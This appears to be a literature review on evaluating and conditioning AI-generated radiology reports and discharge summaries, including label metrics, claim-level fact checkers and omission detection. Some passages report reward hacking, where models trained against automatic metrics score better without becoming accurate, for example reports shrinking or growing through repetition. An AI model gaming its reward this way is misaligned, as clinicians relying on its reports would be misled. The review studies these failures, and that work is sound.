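The evaluation becomes more circular when the score is also a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model writes drafts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* uses agreement between CheXbert labels as one of its rewards and CheXbert again for evaluation. In *EditGRPO* (2025), rewarding only RadGraph F1 and a similar metric lowered the macro-averaged label F1 on the Indiana images from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding label F1 to the reward raised it to 6.1%, while the other metrics fell slightly.

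Such gains do not show whether the reports became more accurate or only scored better with the labeler. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a model on label F1 alone and reached 0.514, with a BLEU-4 of 0.046. A second phase that rewarded word overlap doubled BLEU-4 to 0.097, while label F1 barely changed (0.516). Reports with different wording can therefore have nearly the same label score. Other automatic scores have the same problem. When *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* used RadGraph F1 as the only reward, no other metric improved and the reports became very short.

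Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, tested whether such gains carry over to other data. Their model is a classifier that reads an X-ray, writes out its reasoning and outputs disease labels instead of a report. They rewarded it for matching automatic labels on 1,000 Boston images. This raised its score by 23% on Stanford images but lowered it by 19% on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Stanford images use the same label scheme as the Boston training images, while the NIH images use a different one. The model may therefore have learned labeling habits along with medicine, although differences in patients and equipment could also explain the results.

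### What an independent check requires

Using a second labeler for the final score helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, the second labeler had instructions to follow the first one's conventions, and the paper warns that agreement between the two is not clinical ground truth. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the team took a more useful step. They built another labeler from a different language model because CheXbert's performance varied on their own dataset, and they reported scores from both.

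Checks with two independent labelers still inherit the reference's errors and omissions. A convincing check therefore needs radiologists who look at the image and do not know which system wrote the draft. They should record the size, side, location and course of each finding. Researchers should also settle the training recipe before they see any test results. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* reports a change to its recipe after a first evaluation on both test sets.

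Experts cannot read every draft from every version of a model. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* suggests using automatic metrics to screen large numbers of reports and a smaller set of expert judgments to check whether those metrics still track clinical quality. Researchers would have to repeat the expert check for a new hospital or a new kind of generator, because a metric that worked in one setting may fail in another.

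### Why researchers still use labels

A labeler such as CheXbert is a small network that can process thousands of reports on a hospital's own computer and gives the same report the same labels each time. CRIMSON in its original form sends both texts to GPT-5.2, whose answers vary, so Baharoon and colleagues averaged their main results over five runs. They also trained a smaller open model that hospitals can run locally.

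Label scores are also easy to interpret. Unlike a BERTScore, a label F1 of 0.67 breaks down into specific errors, such as a missed edema and a false pneumonia, which a researcher can check against the two texts.

Comparing labels also catches some gross errors that word overlap misses, such as a deleted "no". In the expert test cases, the label score passed two of the three cases on paraphrases, while BLEU passed one and ROUGE passed none. The label score passed none of the cases on location or measurement. A low label F1 is therefore a good reason to inspect a system if the labeler and the references are sound, but most of the details remain unchecked even when the score is high.

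### Longer and finer label lists

Adding diseases to the list lets a label match check more findings, and newer labelers already cover 55 or 76. Adding details is harder because each detail multiplies the number of labels. With three options for the side of an effusion (left, right, both), three sizes and four courses (new, larger, smaller, unchanged), the single label "pleural effusion" becomes 36 labels, and the classifier needs enough examples of each.

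Syeda-Mahmood, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Chest X-ray Report Generation through Fine-Grained Label Learning*, tried this on a large scale with labels that combine a finding, its presence or absence, and details such as side, location and severity. A program extracted 102,135 labels from about 233,000 reports, but only 457 (78 basic findings and 379 more detailed versions) had at least 100 images to learn from. About 17% of the extracted labels had no close counterpart among the 457.

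Extraction from text worked well. When clinicians checked 5,245 labels from the Indiana reports, they found that the program had missed no findings but had added 168 false ones, mostly because it misread negations. It attached more than 99% of the details to the right finding.

Detailed labels were harder to recognize in images than basic findings, with an average AUC of 0.729 compared with 0.805. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The detailed labels also had less than a third as many training images. A generator conditioned on them would receive more information but also more mistakes. They still helped in this system, which retrieves the report with the most similar label pattern and deletes unsupported sentences. BLEU-4 on the Indiana data rose from 0.32 with basic labels to 0.49 with both kinds,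 but it measures word overlap and can't show whether the added details were right.

Changes over time need their own labels. Zhou and colleagues describe RECAP, a generator that classifies the change since the previous image as better, stable or worse. The underlying dataset labels change in each region of the chest, but RECAP predicts it only for the whole image. A single label can't describe a patient whose effusion shrinks while a pneumothorax grows. Xu and colleagues' software package includes a scoring metric, Temporal Entity F1, which compares the words for worsening, improvement and stability in the generated and reference reports.

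Finer labels also make it harder to decide what counts as a match. If labels must match exactly, "small effusion" and "tiny effusion" are a mismatch, just like "small effusion" and "large effusion". CRIMSON handles this with written rules. It ignores the difference between "small" and "tiny", and it treats a difference in lung nodule size as significant if it is more than 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or more than 4 mm for nodules 6 mm or larger. CLEAR, another recent metric that Baharoon and colleagues describe, turns each report into a table of conditions and their attributes, so it doesn't need a new label for every combination.

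These structured comparisons can catch most of the errors listed in the table of undetected errors, but they depend more on the program that fills in the structure. In *TransXplainRRG*, a language model that polished the reports sometimes changed the interpretation or certainty of a finding, and a model that converts a report into a table could make the same mistake. The structure also needs a separate field for recommendations, and if the program merges two contradictory statements into one entry, the contradiction is lost.

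## Conditioning summaries of written records on diagnoses and entities

A hospital record usually already contains the diagnoses in words, whereas a classifier has to infer them from pixels when the source is an X-ray. A program can extract the diagnoses from the notes or look them up in the billing codes or the problem list, a running list of the patient's conditions. It can also link each diagnosis to the sentence it came from, so that a reader can check the wording.

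The hard part is now to decide which mentions are true of this patient today, and which of those belong in the summary. Here is an invented record of a 66-year-old woman. (A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the arteries of the lung.)

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Billing code, 2021 stay | Breast cancer |
| Problem list, copied forward since 2021 | Breast cancer, on chemotherapy |
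| Oncology letter, 2022 | Treatment complete, no sign of cancer |
| Admission note, May 3 | Short of breath. Type 2 diabetes, metformin 500 mg twice daily. Mother had a stroke |
| CT request, May 3 | Rule out pulmonary embolism |
| CT report, May 3 | No pulmonary embolism. Pneumonia in the right lower lobe |
| Progress note, May 5 | Metformin increased to 1,000 mg twice daily |

A search for disease names finds breast cancer, diabetes, stroke, pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. Each comes from an entry in the record, but only diabetes and pneumonia are this patient's current diagnoses.

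### Guiding the model with clinical concepts

An early approach, *Ontology-Aware Clinical Abstractive Summarization* (MacAvaney, Sotudeh et al., 2019), gave the summarizer a list of medical terms along with the text. The terms came from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how medical concepts relate to each other. A radiologist found that the resulting summaries of radiology reports were less likely to omit important details.

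Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Discharge Summary Hospital Course Summarisation of In Patient Electronic Health Record Text*, extended the idea to whole hospital stays:

1. A program called MedCAT finds medical terms in the notes and links them to SNOMED CT, a standard clinical ontology.
2. Filters remove terms that the notes negate, that concern a relative, or that are not diagnoses, such as "stroke" in "stroke clinic".
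3. One encoder reads the notes and another reads the remaining terms, each at the position where it occurs in the notes.
4. The decoder, from a language model called BART, draws on both encoders for every word it writes.

In the invented record, the filters should remove the mother's stroke and the CT report's "no pulmonary embolism". They could miss the CT request because "rule out" is not a negation. No filter checks whether a diagnosis is out of date.

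The team trained and tested the system on 47,591 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a Boston dataset, and 1,586 stays of stroke patients at King's College Hospital in London. Guiding the system by problems raised ROUGE from 32.7 to 34.7 on the Boston data and from 22.1 to 26.6 on the London data. Both gains came with a version of BART already trained on biomedical papers. Without that training, guidance slightly lowered the Boston score.

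The evidence on faithfulness is much weaker. Two clinicians reviewed 40 cases and rated 58% of the guided summaries as acceptably consistent with the notes, compared with 90% of the physicians' own. For the unguided model, the paper reports "55% (27/40)", but 27 of 40 is 68%, so it is unclear whether guidance helped or hurt. In one case, a generated summary described the patient as hypoxic (lacking oxygen) on admission to intensive care, although the physician had written that there was no documented hypoxia at the hospital. All the models also left out more than half of the clinical concepts in the physicians' summaries.

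The method requires a second encoder and depends on its term extractor, MedCAT. Searle and colleagues configured MedCAT to avoid extracting false terms, so it probably misses some real ones.

### Planning each sentence around entities in the notes

A long stay produces far too many concepts for one summary. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024), in *SPEER*, counted an average of 1,666 mentions of problems, treatments and tests per stay. Once they had grouped synonyms such as "DM2" and "diabetes type 2", 473 distinct concepts remained, and only 5.7% of these appeared in the physician's summary. They therefore gave the selection to a separate program:

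1. A small classifier reads the notes and predicts which concepts belong in the summary.
2. The system puts double braces around every mention of these concepts in the notes.
3. Before each sentence, the language model lists the marked entities it is about to use. It then writes the sentence and moves on to the next list.
4. The software deletes the lists from the finished text.

With the invented record, the model might list "{{metformin}}" and then write a sentence about the new dose. The braces leave the drug's name in its place in the notes, next to "increased to 1,000 mg", whereas a separate list of entities would lose that context.

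Adams and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral and Zephyr, on about 167,000 stays at Columbia University's hospital in New York. For comparison, they trained versions that received the selected concepts as a plain list in the prompt. The table gives averages over three test sets, two from Columbia and one from MIMIC-III. Coverage is the share of concepts found in both the notes and the physician's summary that the generated summary also mentions.

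| Model | Guidance | Coverage | Entity mentions not found in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 33.9% | 12.6% |
| Mistral | List in the prompt | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral | SPEER | 43.0% | 7.8% |
| Zephyr | None | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Zephyr | List in the prompt | 41.5% | 13.2% |
| SPEER on Zephyr | SPEER | 43.9% | 8.4% |

The plain list improved coverage, but it made Mistral mention more entities not in the notes. Another automatic faithfulness score fell for both models. Adams and colleagues suspect that the models learned to rely on the list and used the notes less. The lists used in training came from the reference, as did PromptMRG's disease labels.

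The braces alone did little to correct this. On the newer Columbia stays, 15.2% of Zephyr's mentions were unsupported with the list, 14.7% with braces, and 12.2% when the model also planned each sentence. Even with this planning, about a third of the selected concepts never reached the text, and about a quarter of the source concepts in the text had not been selected.

No clinician judged these summaries, and the measure of unsupported mentions is lenient. It counts an entity as supported if a synonym occurs anywhere in the notes, and the synonym-matching program treats "leukocytosis" (a high white blood cell count) and "WBC count" as the same concept. A summary could therefore report leukocytosis in a patient whose count was normal, and the mention would still count as supported.

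The first stage of training took ten days on two graphics processors. The plans also lengthen the output, so the team doubled its length limit. Both models have only 7 billion parameters, and the paper does not test whether a much larger model would still benefit from the plans.

### Constraining decoding with an ontology

Another approach changes how the model chooses words without changing the model itself. *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients* (2023) describes a system that constrains medical terminology to make hospital courses more factual. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) uses the relations between concepts in SNOMED CT to guide word choice.

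Their system takes one note at a time and asks the language model to summarize what the note says about one concept, such as "drug". The model keeps ten candidate answers in parallel. After every ten tokens (words or parts of words), the system scores the new text of each candidate:

score = H + P + S.

H is 3 times the share of medical concepts in the new text that are subtypes of the concept in question. P increases when the new text includes concepts that the ontology links to that concept in other ways, such as body temperature for fever. S is 10 times the ROUGE-2 score, which measures the two-word sequences shared by the candidate and the note.

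For the concept "drug", the text "metformin for diabetes" contains two concepts, one of them a drug, so H is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. "Metformin 1,000 mg" gets the full 3. "Insulin 10 units" also gets 3, even though the woman in the invented record never took insulin, because the ontology lists insulin as a drug and contains nothing about this patient. Only S links the answer to the note, and it favors similar wording but does not rule out any answer.

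The system then keeps the answers about concepts typical of the kind of summary being written, and the same model turns them into prose. The scoring applies to the answers, not to this final rewrite.

Mehenni and Zouaq tested the method on 400 stays from MIMIC-III. With the small model Phi-3, the share of concepts in the hospital course that were absent from the notes fell from 45.7% to 38.0%. With Zephyr, it fell only from 45.4% to 43.8%. These rates are far higher than those for SPEER, but the two sets of rates come from different programs for finding and matching concepts. The baseline wrote its summary in a single pass, so part of the gain may come from asking about one concept at a time.

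A second test measured the effect of the ontology scores alone. An automatic checker rated how well the notes supported each answer, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.83 when the models chose the most likely next word and 0.90 with the ontology scores. Ordinary search over several candidates, without those scores, reached 0.85 with Phi-3 and 0.87 with Zephyr.

Mehenni (2025), in the master's thesis *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, repeated the comparison with four other models and 5,005 notes. A judge model rated the constrained answers as better supported than answers built by always taking the most likely next word in 58% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Against ordinary search over several candidates, the constrained answers won 48% to 63% of cases, losing narrowly on one model, which had extra medical training. The judge's choice sometimes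 changed when the two answers swapped places, so Mehenni ran every comparison in both orders.

The thesis also reports that the model sometimes gives an irrelevant answer when a concept isn't in the note. This is a side effect of the scoring, which gives no credit for "N/A" even though the prompt calls for that answer in such cases.

The method needs no training, but running it takes a lot of computation. A stay with 20 notes and 30 concepts per note would require 600 queries, each with ten candidates. Neither the paper nor the thesis includes an evaluation by clinicians.

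### Conditioning on writing instructions

In *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control*, Koraş, Bahnan and colleagues (2025) used a condition that contains no diagnoses. They worked on Discharge Me!, a 2024 competition based on 109,168 discharge summaries from Boston. The organizers removed the hospital course and the patient's discharge instructions from each summary, and the model has to write these two parts from the rest of the summary and the radiology reports.

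The team trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, on this task. In some versions, the prompt ends with a short guide to the purpose, outline, tone and format of the text. In others, the model writes a topic heading and a question before each passage, which a clinician could edit before the model continues.

Without any guide, the model averaged 0.363 across eight automatic metrics, above the competition winner's 0.332. Writing instructions raised the average to 0.420, and topics and instructions together raised it to 0.445. With instructions, AlignScore, the metric meant to capture factual consistency, rose from 0.359 to 0.403 overall, but only from 0.290 to 0.304 for hospital courses alone. The competition computes AlignScore against the reference, so it does not measure faithfulness.

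The instructions also gave the model some help that it would not have in practice, because a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote them after reading the text that the smaller model had to produce. The larger model was told not to reveal patient details, but an outline still shows what the physician chose to cover.

To test human-written instructions, a medical student wrote 600 of them in 95 hours, or nine and a half minutes each. On the 300 summaries they covered, the average score was 0.369 without instructions, 0.391 with the student's and 0.423 with the larger model's. The student's instructions therefore produced less than half the gain of the larger model's, although AlignScore was as high with them.

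Koraş and colleagues argue that writing such a guide would take little work because a hospital would need only one per task. In the experiments, however, every text had its own guide, so the effect of a shared guide is unknown.

### Billing codes and recorded diagnoses

The Discharge Me! data include billing codes for every stay, but Koraş and colleagues did not give them to the model. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that condition a discharge summary directly on billing codes or predicted diagnoses are hard to find. The closest example is *UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"* (2024), which describes a competition entry whose prompts combine extracted concepts with sections of the record, including the discharge diagnosis. The system in *LCDS* (2025) controls content differently, using text similarity to identify which parts of the record feed a discharge summary and adding medical rules to the prompt.

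One obstacle to conditioning on diagnosis codes is that the final codes for a stay often do not exist when a physician needs the draft, because clinical coders rely on the hospital course to assign them (*Harmonising the Clinical Melody*, 2024). An experiment that used the final codes would give the model information derived from the text it is supposed to write, much like reference-derived labels in radiology. Codes from earlier stays are available in time but may be out of date.

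### True names in false sentences

From the invented record, a model could write:

"A 66-year-old woman with breast cancer on chemotherapy and a previous stroke was admitted with pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. She has diabetes and takes metformin 500 mg twice daily."

| Error | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer on chemotherapy | The billing code and the copied problem-list entry are outdated |
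| Previous stroke | The model attaches the mother's illness to the patient |
| Pulmonary embolism | The reason for a test becomes its result |
| Metformin 500 mg | The drug is right, but the dose is from before May 5 |

The draft mentions seven problems and treatments, and all seven names occur in the record. By the measure in *SPEER*, none of them is a hallucination, although four of the statements are false. The measure that Mehenni and Zouaq used would also miss these errors. To find them, a checker has to compare whole claims with the record instead of single names.

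Copying makes the outdated diagnosis harder to spot, because the code and the problem list look like independent confirmations even though both date from 2021. Repetition can also affect which concepts a system selects. The classifier in *SPEER* takes into account how often the notes mention a concept, because important concepts tend to recur, but so does an old diagnosis that staff paste into every daily note.

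A link to the source helps only if it leads to the right sentence. A reader who follows a link from "breast cancer" to the problem list will find it confirmed there and may never see the oncology letter. A safer conditioning input would give each entity's status, date and the person it refers to, for example "pulmonary embolism: suspected May 3, excluded by CT the same day". The filters that Searle and colleagues used cover part of this, but not dates or doses.

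### What a diagnosis list leaves open

A correct list of diagnoses containing only pneumonia and type 2 diabetes would fit both a woman who went home after three days with antibiotic tablets and one who spent a week on a ventilator. It would also omit any change in the patient's metformin dose, the reason for it, and who should check her blood sugar next.

Diagnoses take up less of a discharge summary than of a chest X-ray report. In the physicians' summaries that Adams and colleagues analyzed, 49% of the entities were problems, which include symptoms as well as diagnoses. Another 34% were treatments and 17% were tests. Even a complete list of these entities would leave out the order of events and the reasons for decisions.

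A list of entities extracted from earlier notes would also leave out most plans. Adams and colleagues noticed that sentence planning made the model write fewer sentences that contained no entity, such as one about seeing the family doctor in two weeks. The notes often did not support such sentences, so dropping them made the summaries more faithful, but the next doctor still needs to know the plan. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that a discharge summary must also cover what should happen after the stay. The physician decides some of that only while writing the summary, so it cannot be in the earlier notes.

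## Detecting unsupported and missing statements

Every disease and drug in the false draft about the 66-year-old woman occurs somewhere in her record, so a program that only looks up names finds no errors. Other checkers work on claims, which are statements that are each true or false on their own. Most split the text into claims, retrieve evidence for each, decide whether the evidence supports it, and combine the decisions into a score.

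### One paragraph in four steps

Leaving aside the woman's age and sex, the draft contains seven claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the record | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She has breast cancer | Problem list: breast cancer. Oncology letter, 2022: no sign of cancer | Contradicted |
| She is on chemotherapy | Problem list: on chemotherapy. Oncology letter, 2022: treatment complete | Contradicted |
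| She has had a stroke | Admission note: mother had a stroke | Not mentioned |
| She has a pulmonary embolism | CT request: rule out. CT report: none | Contradicted |
| She has pneumonia | CT report: pneumonia | Supported |
| She has diabetes | Admission note: type 2 diabetes | Supported |
| She takes metformin 500 mg twice daily | Admission note: 500 mg. Progress note, May 5: 1,000 mg | Contradicted |

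The record supports two of the seven claims, or 29%. If the search returns only the entry whose wording is closest to each claim, it finds the old problem list for the cancer and the chemotherapy, and the admission note for the metformin. The score then rises to five out of seven, or 71%, even though every decision is correct given the evidence retrieved.

### Entailment models, questions and judges

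An entailment model classifies whether one text implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. These models are small and fast, but they are usually trained on short sentence pairs, so a long record must be split into pieces.

A question-answering checker turns a claim in the draft into a question, such as "What dose of metformin does she take?" It answers the question once from the draft and once from the record, then compares the answers. This works well for doses and dates, but it only finds errors that its questions cover.

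Most recent systems use a judge model with written instructions. It can recognize paraphrases and weigh several notes together, but its verdicts depend on the instructions. The judge in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* accepts a claim only if the evidence states or clearly paraphrases every detail, and it must quote the supporting passage so a person can check it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), the judge compares claims with a clinician's reference summary, and its instructions also treat certainty as part of the claim. If the reference mentions only possible pneumonia, stating "pneumonia" without qualification counts as a contradiction.

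Several language models can check the same fact and vote on it. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had five models check facts from summaries of cancer research papers. The models agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.40), as did the human experts (0.43). But the panel of models agreed with the panel of experts at 0.67 when a fact needed four of the five votes to pass. Voting seems to cancel out many individual mistakes, at least for research papers, which are shorter and more consistent than patient records.

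### VeriFact and the problem of rare errors

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks a summary of a patient's records against the patient's notes. The language model Llama 3.1 70B splits both the summary and the notes into claims. For each claim in the summary, a search finds up to 50 related statements from the notes, along with each note's type and time. The model then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covers contradictions and claims that are only partly right.

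In one example, a generated summary stated that a man with an infected bile duct needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes showing that doctors had placed the tube for a procedure, and it marked the claim as not supported. A keyword search would have missed the error because both "intubated" and "septic shock" appear in the record.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements from hospital courses of 100 patients in MIMIC-III. Three clinicians labeled each statement, and a majority vote or a discussion settled disagreements. On model-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact matched this consensus on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. The comparison somewhat favors VeriFact, because a consensus of several people is less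 noisy than one person's opinion.

High agreement is also easy to reach when most claims are correct. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims in its sample summary as supported. If those verdicts are right, a program that accepted every claim would score 90% on this summary. Among claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way lowers agreement. When one of three clinicians objects, only one of the three pairs agrees, so 34% suggests that usually only one clinician objected.

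*CliniCIRCA* (2026) shows the same pattern for a judge model that checked psychiatric patients' timelines. The model's agreement with clinicians was 0.986 on correct events and 0.669 on the rare errors.

Rare errors also produce many false alarms. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. In a test set where half the claims are false, 95% of its flags are right. In a real draft where 2% are false, the share falls to

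(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27.

Nearly three in four flags would then be false alarms.

### Where splitting and retrieval break

Splitting can create errors that the draft did not contain. One summary in VeriFact's test listed a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and stated that these tests "showed no evidence of" heart and lung disease or an infection around the eye. The splitter produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, although that test does not examine the eye. Splitting can also lose a negation. "No pneumonia or effusion" has to become two negative claims, and a splitter that applies the "no" only to pneumonia produces the claim that the patient has an effusion.

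Leaving sentences whole avoids this, but a sentence with one true half and one false half has no single correct label. In the human-written hospital courses, 19.8% of the sentences were also fragments, instructions or questions, which are neither true nor false. After a language model split the text, the share was 0.4%.

Retrieval mattered more than any other setting. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians rose with the number of retrieved statements and was still rising at 50, the most that the team's hardware allowed. But retrieving more statements doesn't solve the problem of dates. Chung and colleagues tried ordering the evidence by time and by relevance, and neither order was clearly better. They suspect that the judge made little use of the notes' dates. Checking a claim such as "takes metformin 500 mg", which was true on May 3 and false on May 5, depends entirely on those dates.

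Some claims need evidence from several notes. For example, confirming that doctors doubled the metformin dose requires both the admission note and the progress note. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* divides long records into chunks and accepts a claim only if a single chunk supports all of it. If the two notes fall into different chunks, this method rejects the claim even though it is true.

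VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a later note corrects a mistake, VeriFact can still use the original as evidence. Searching the patient's whole record instead of only the current stay improved agreement with the clinicians, but it brings in more old entries like the woman's problem list.

### RadFact, GREEN and RadMatch

Radiology reports are short enough for a judge model to process two at once, so retrieval is unnecessary. The leading metrics compare the draft with a reference report and do not use the image.

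RadFact splits the draft and reference reports into phrases with one finding each. It then checks whether the reference supports each draft phrase, to find unsupported statements, and whether the draft supports each reference phrase, to find omissions. Each result is only yes or no, and doesn't include the type or seriousness of the error.

GREEN, whose scores appeared in earlier comparisons, has a language model count the matching findings and the clinically significant errors in the six categories used by Yu and colleagues. The score is

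GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors).

A report with four matching findings and one significant error gets a GREEN score of 0.8. GREEN's instructions, as printed in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), are contradictory because they define categories for false and missing findings but limit the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), GREEN was worse than RadFact at distinguishing clinically meaningful differences from harmless ones.

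*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness. When an earlier project used GREEN as a training reward, reports grew up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. The paper's own metric extracts the findings from each report separately, matches them, and grades each match on ten attributes, including side, severity and certainty. It also records normal findings and rates how urgent each finding is. If a doctor ordered a CT scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, leaving "no pulmonary embolism" out of the draft is a critical error.

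On the 2023 data from Yu and colleagues, RadMatch's error counts ranked reports much as the radiologists' counts did, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.63 for GREEN, and agreement between the radiologists was 0.81. On a new set of 300 altered CT reports, RadMatch reached 0.45 for significant errors and CRIMSON reached 0.35. Agreement between the radiologists on this set was 0.40 for significant errors and 0.69 for all errors, so they disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which were present.

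Splitting the reports into findings did not itself improve these correlations. Asking the same judge model once for the number of significant errors gave a correlation of 0.81 on the 2023 data. The longer procedure does let a person trace each error to a pair of findings. Three radiologists reviewed the decisions for 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors that RadMatch had counted, but they downgraded or rejected 25 of the 100 errors it had classified as significant.

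Corbière and colleagues then compared CT report generators with a fixed template that describes everything as normal. Of 41 combinations of model and dataset, 38 had a significantly higher number of serious errors per report than the template. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the studies whose reference described a prostate. Because RadMatch treats the reference as ground truth, a few apparent errors may be true findings that the radiologist left out, but such omissions can't explain a result like Merlin's.

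### Why omissions are harder to find

A summary is supposed to leave out most of the source, so someone must decide which facts are important before checking the summary for omissions.

Experts agree even less on relevance than on facts. When Stenzl and colleagues asked people to rank three summaries of the same paper by relevance, the experts' kappa was 0.11.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), senior physicians picked three key facts, such as a new diagnosis or a change in treatment, from the human-written discharge summary for each of 30 hospital stays. A jury of ten language models then voted on whether a generated summary contained each fact. MedFactEval therefore compares the generated summary only with the parts of the reference that a physician considered essential.

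On summaries by one system, the jury's verdicts agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with an average of 0.67 for a single physician. On summaries by another system, the jury's kappa was only 0.02 higher than a single physician's. The jury also detected subtler errors, such as a draft that said a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban when the patient had switched to it from another drug.

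The method can't detect the omission of a fourth important fact, and only 5 of the 90 key facts concerned follow-up. Because the facts come from a finished discharge summary, the method is useful for comparing systems but can't screen a draft before a physician has written that summary.

Using the entire reference as the list of important facts can also penalize a draft for leaving out facts that the notes don't support. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* introduces FairSumEval, which checks each fact in 200 physician-written summaries and in generated ones against both the earlier notes and the other summary. The notes supported only 18.8% of the physicians' 33,522 facts. The drafts by Llama-3.3-70B lacked 30,915 of those facts, but the notes supported only 4,210 of the missing ones. A comparison with the reference alone would count all 30,915 as omissions. It would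 also count 6,231 facts in the drafts as additions, although the notes supported more than half of them.

The 18.8% is probably too low as a general estimate. The judge was strict, and Chung and colleagues point out that MIMIC-III, the source of the data, has notes from intensive care but none from the hospital's other wards. Even so, the drafts left out two thirds of the physicians' facts that did have support, which a model could have included.

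Other systems estimate importance without a reference. Lin and colleagues describe MED-OMIT, which weights a missing fact by how much it would change a simulated list of possible diagnoses, and CARE, in which judge models rate the importance of every source sentence and whether the summary covers it, with calibrated thresholds for both. Their own system, OmitEHR, learns importance from the past. A language model marked which sentences in the notes of 3,500 earlier stays had made it into the physicians' hospital courses, and a smaller network learned to predict this. For a new stay, the network ranks all sentences, and a judge model checks the top 100:

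candidate omissions = 100 most important sentences that the draft does not cover.

In the review that found 5.6 omissions per summary, two clinicians saw the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each draft. Of OmitEHR's candidates, 56% were confirmed as meaningful omissions by at least one clinician and 28% by both. When a language model rated importance instead, the figures were 33% and 7%. OmitEHR takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

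The review measured how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many omissions went unflagged. A typical stay has more than 200 sentences with at least some link to the physician's summary, so the top 100 cannot include them all. The clinicians also saw only suspected omissions, with no harmless sentences for comparison, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed any sentence as an omission. A network trained on past summaries also learns the habits in them, so if physicians at a hospital rarely record why they stopped a drug, OmitEHR will learn to treat the reason as unimportant.

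### When an inference counts as a hallucination

A checker also needs a rule for statements that follow from the source but don't appear in it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that strict grounding penalizes good medical writing. When its judge accepted only explicit statements, it rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Both restate the patient's words in medical terms, and few clinicians would call them hallucinations. The paper does not report how much of the drop in the hallucination rate, from 35% to 9%, came from accepting such synonyms.

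Besides synonyms and plausible diagnoses, the looser judge accepts stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" and a suggested specialist referral that the doctor never mentioned. It labels a claim hallucinated only if no other explanation fits. The paper argues that doctors interpret what patients tell them, and that a model trained to avoid all inference would write faithful but incomplete notes.

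However, a reader cannot verify an inference that looks like a recorded fact. The paper's sample note includes the peptic ulcer, which the doctor never diagnosed, without the word "probable". Anyone who reads the note later will assume that the doctor made this diagnosis, and a program that summarizes the note will process it as a diagnosis. Under the rules in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, a claim that the reference does not mention is unsupported, even if it is plausible.

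The same note gives the patient's age as 54 and a smoking history of 15 pack-years, but neither number is in the transcript. The patient mentioned smoking for about fifteen years but not how much, so the pack-years figure is an inference stated as fact. It assumes a pack a day, and at half a pack the figure would be 7.5. The paper's claim-by-claim comparison of the two judges omits both numbers. It includes two clear fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, but neither appears in the printed note. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the looser judge still catches important fabrications.

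Human writers also include unsupported statements. Stenzl and colleagues found that 41% of the facts in human-written lay summaries of research papers had no support in the papers' abstracts, probably because the writers had added background for their readers.

A separate label for inferences would resolve much of the dispute over whether they count as errors. For example, "Probable peptic ulcer, inferred from burning pain after meals and daily ibuprofen" keeps the medical reasoning and lets the doctor confirm or delete the diagnosis. Studies could then report separate rates for contradictions, inventions and inferences, and readers could apply their own standard.

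### Tests with planted errors

Finding real errors takes clinicians many hours, so researchers often plant errors in correct reports and test whether a checker finds them. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to add three errors, chosen from 12 kinds, to each chest X-ray report. These include false findings, added devices, contradictions, typos, and changes to a finding's side, severity or measurements. Three radiologists helped define the 12 kinds, partly from mistakes an actual report generator had made.

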